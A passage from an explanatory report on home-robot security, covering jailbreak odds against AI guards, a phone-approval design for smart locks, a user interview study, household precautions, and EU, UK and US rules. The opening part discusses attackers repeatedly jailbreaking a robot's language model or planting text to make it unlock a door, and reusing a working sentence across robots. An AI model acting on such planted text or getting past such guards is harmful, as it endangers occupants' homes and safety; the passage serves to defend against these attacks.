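To keep that chance below 1%, the guard would have to stop 99.95% of attempts, which is far better than any guard in the comparison did. Attempts are not really independent. A guard that has blocked one sentence will probably block a similar one, which helps the owner. But an attacker learns from each refusal, and one who finds a sentence that works can reuse it on every robot of the same model.

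Limiting attempts protects a language model less than it protects a PIN. An attacker with three tries has a 14% chance of getting past a guard that blocks 95% of attempts, compared with a 0.03% chance of guessing a four-digit PIN. Attempts against a language model are also hard to count, because a harmful request can look like ordinary conversation.

A guard can still be useful as an extra layer. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a check placed immediately before a physical action can stop a robot even if its other defences have failed. It warns that such checks can be too slow or cause frequent false stops. For a lock, the check does not have to involve an AI model at all. It could work like this:

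1. The robot's model asks the lock's server to open the front door.
2. The server sends a request to the owner's phone. An ordinary program writes the message from the command itself, for example "Unlock front door", so planted text cannot change what the owner reads.
3. The owner approves with a fingerprint or the phone's passcode, and the phone signs the approval.
4. The server checks that the approval matches this request and is less than a minute old, then opens the lock.

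The robot cannot approve its own requests, so a jailbreak only sends a message to the owner's phone, however often the attacker tries. Twenty messages in an evening would also warn the owner. The main weakness is that people who approve requests every day may stop reading them. An intruder who controls the phone can also approve requests, as can a robot with access to the owner's accounts on the phone.

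Requiring approval by phone can delay help in an emergency. If an elderly person has fallen and paramedics are outside, the person who has to approve entry may be asleep or have no signal. A family could let a second relative approve, or keep a key in a coded box outside.

A robot with hands could turn the latch without going through the lock's server. The maker could require the same approval before the robot's motor controller carries out a door-opening movement, but this would do little to stop an intruder with root access who can drive the motors directly.

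### What people say they want

For *Is it always watching?* (Bell, Kwesi and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Duke University interviewed 19 American adults in March and April 2024, all of whom had a smart-home device and had used an AI chatbot. The researchers showed them the specification of a social robot, one designed to interact with people, and asked about it in seven situations, such as buying it for a child or for an elderly relative. The specification combined features of five real products, including Amazon's Astro and Enabot's EBO X. The participants believed that a company was developing the robot, and the researchers told them the truth afterwards.

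About half raised concerns about sound and video recording. Only a few worried that the robot could move around and map the home, although one imagined it going through her purse and looking at her credit cards. Most had few worries about buying such a robot for themselves, but most were concerned about a child using one.

When the researchers asked which protections they expected, some participants wanted the robot to signal with a light or sound when it was collecting data. A few wanted to review and delete recordings, or to cover or unplug the sensors, and one asked for a "kill switch". Parental controls were the most common request among those worried about children. Some wanted stronger laws, and almost all expected clear information about security and data use.

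Several of these wishes would give less protection than the participants probably expected, because an intruder with root access can keep the light off and a maker may keep deleted recordings. The kill switch is a better idea, provided it cuts the power. Nobody mentioned the risk that the robot's AI model might memorise private information in training and reveal it to someone else, and the researchers did not report anyone asking for ownership checks or separate keys. Buyers can't see those protections, so makers are unlikely to add them because of demand alone.

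The sample was small, mostly highly educated and aged 35 to 54, and about half the participants had not heard of social robots. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that people who have lived with a robot might answer differently. The interviews reveal a range of concerns, but they can't show how many Americans share them.

### What a household can do

Most household measures cost some convenience, and the strongest remove functions that people bought the robot for.

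| Step | What it helps to prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Use a password that no other account has, with two-factor authentication if the app offers it | Logins with stolen passwords | An extra step on a new phone |
| Remove old users and change the password when someone moves out | Spying by a former partner or flatmate | Everyone else has to log in again |
| Turn on automatic updates | Attacks through flaws the maker has fixed | Restarts and occasional changes to features |
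| Put the robot on a separate Wi-Fi network | Attacks that spread between the robot and other devices | Some app functions may stop working |
| Block the robot's internet access | Attacks through the maker's servers, telemetry and remote operators | Remote viewing, updates, cloud AI and sometimes the whole app |
| Cover the camera, or shut the robot in a cupboard when it is not in use | Spying through the camera, even by an intruder with root access | Scheduled cleaning, and navigation on camera-guided models |
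| Do not connect the robot or a voice assistant to the door lock | Unlocking through planted text or a spoken command | The owner has to let visitors in another way |
| Choose a vacuum without a camera or microphone | Theft of pictures and most sound | No remote viewing, and more collisions with cables and socks |

The first three steps are worth taking in almost every home, because they cost little and address attacks that have happened. Keeping the robot disconnected from the lock is also sensible for now. Blocking internet access makes little sense for a pet-monitoring robot, since the owner could no longer watch the pet from work.

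Keeping a robot offline makes it hard to update. An offline vacuum keeps any Bluetooth flaw it had when the owner disconnected it, so disconnecting suits a detached house better than a flat with many neighbours in Bluetooth range. The owner could reconnect the robot every few months to install updates, but it might also send stored data then.

CIIRC recommends stricter network separation for organisations, with a firewall that blocks all the robot's traffic except approved connections. It also suggests recording the robot's traffic during its first start-up to learn which servers it normally contacts. Some home routers keep a simpler log of each device's connections. The log doesn't show what was sent, but a vacuum that uploads several gigabytes overnight is worth investigating.

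Changing the robot's software is a poor option for most households. When researchers tried to switch off the G1's telemetry programs, the robot's software restarted them and kept their settings encrypted. CIIRC says unauthorised changes also void the warranty, and the owner may lose the official app and updates.

### What European law requires

The main EU law is the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers products with digital elements, including home robots. Makers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), citing the Commission, reports that the main obligations apply from 11 December 2027.

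The reporting duties cover actively exploited vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that someone has used maliciously, and severe incidents affecting a product's security. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of either and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due one month after the 72-hour notification. These reports go through a single online platform to a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

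Makers have to fill in a web form for each event on the CRA Single Reporting Platform, which does not yet accept voluntary reports of other flaws, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). The reports go to the authorities, but Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* (2026) notes that makers must also inform affected users.

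From December 2027, makers may not sell a new robot with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and its default settings must be secure. Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025) reproduces the wording of both rules. Robots must also be protected against unauthorised access, receive security updates, collect only the data they need, and let users delete their data permanently. Makers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. A company that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

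Unlike many older product rules, the EU Cyber Resilience Act covers the maker's servers. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that a cloud service counts as part of the product if the maker is responsible for it and the product needs it for one of its functions. The servers involved in the DJI and Shark flaws fit that description.

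Since 1 August 2025, the EU's Radio Equipment Directive has also required devices that can communicate over the internet, including robots with Wi-Fi, to protect users' personal data and not harm the network. Devices that handle payments must also protect against fraud. The DJI Romo reached European shops that autumn with a server fault that exposed customers' homes. The rules cover the device itself, so a test of the robot would not necessarily have found that fault.

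#### The Ecovacs flaw under the new rules

The reporting duties would not have applied when the Ecovacs PIN flaw became public in December 2023, five months before the hijackings in American homes. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) explains that a newly discovered flaw does not have to be reported if there is no evidence of malicious use. For the same reason, SharkNinja would not have had to report the Shark flaw during the 131 days the company took to fix it.

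Under the main duties, Ecovacs would have had to fix the flaw without delay, and once it knew of the flaw, it could not lawfully have sold new robots in Europe that still had it. But "without delay" is not a fixed number of days, so the company could have argued over what was reasonable.

The hijackings of May 2024 would probably have triggered the reporting duties. Although the homes were in the United States, the duties appear to apply wherever an incident happens if the product is also sold in Europe, as these robots were. Ecovacs blamed stolen passwords, so it might have argued that nobody had exploited a flaw in the robot. But strangers had used the cameras and driven the robots, which looks like a severe incident. Ecovacs would then have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming reasonably certain of what had happened, and to tell affected owners such as Swenson.

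The main duties will not generally cover robots already in people's homes, because they apply to products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 only if the maker substantially modifies them afterwards. The reporting duties do cover these robots, and Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) adds that they continue after the maker stops supporting a model. A company may therefore have to report that criminals are using an old robot to spy on people, without having to repair it.

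### British and American rules

The UK's product security regime has applied to connected consumer products since 29 April 2024 and has three main requirements. Each product must have a unique password or let the user set one, and the maker must publish a way to report security problems and state how long the product will receive security updates. The regime sets no minimum period for updates, so a maker can comply by promising a short one.

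The password rule would probably have prohibited the Ebo Air's shared administrator password. It would not have covered the shared key behind UniPwn, because the British rules exclude cryptographic keys from their definition of a password. None of the three requirements covers ownership checks on the maker's servers. The requirements are easy to verify and prevent some old mistakes, but they did not cover the largest exposures of home robots in 2026.

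The United States has no comparable general law for consumer robots. In 2024 the FCC approved the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for wireless products that meet security standards. A code on the label is meant to give buyers information such as how to change the default password and how long updates will last. Makers with poor security can leave the label off, so it is most useful if shops or large buyers insist on it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about security, as it did with Ring, but usually only after the harm has happened.

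### The dispute over country-of-origin bans

Whether the FCC's July 2026 ban on new foreign-made robots covers a robot depends mainly on where its maker designs and builds it. European and British rules apply the same requirements to makers from any country.

Supporters of a ban can argue that testing a robot cannot show what its maker will do later. The maker can change the firmware with an update and read whatever reaches its servers. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese company might be unable to refuse a request for recordings, even if it has patched its robots' security flaws. Supporters can also cite the remote-access tunnel in Unitree's Go1 and the telemetry from its G1.

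Opponents of a ban on Chinese products can point out that the Shark flaw, the spying at Ring and the leak of iRobot's test pictures all involved American companies. The flaws in Chinese robots were ordinary mistakes that other makers could still repeat under a ban. There also seems to be no public case in which a Chinese maker passed recordings from a home robot to its government, although outsiders would probably not find out if one had.

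A ban deals with one kind of attacker, a government with power over the maker. That may matter a lot in the home of a diplomat or a defence engineer. For most households, the evidence suggests that the likelier attackers are strangers online, people nearby and companies' own staff, and rules on access and updates protect against all of these better than a ban does. Such rules can also apply equally to Chinese and American robots.

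The American ban could weaken security in homes that already have a foreign robot. If the FCC does not extend its permission for updates beyond 1 January 2029, a vacuum bought in 2026 might stop receiving them after little more than two years. By contrast, a robot first sold in the EU in 2028 should normally get updates for at least five years.
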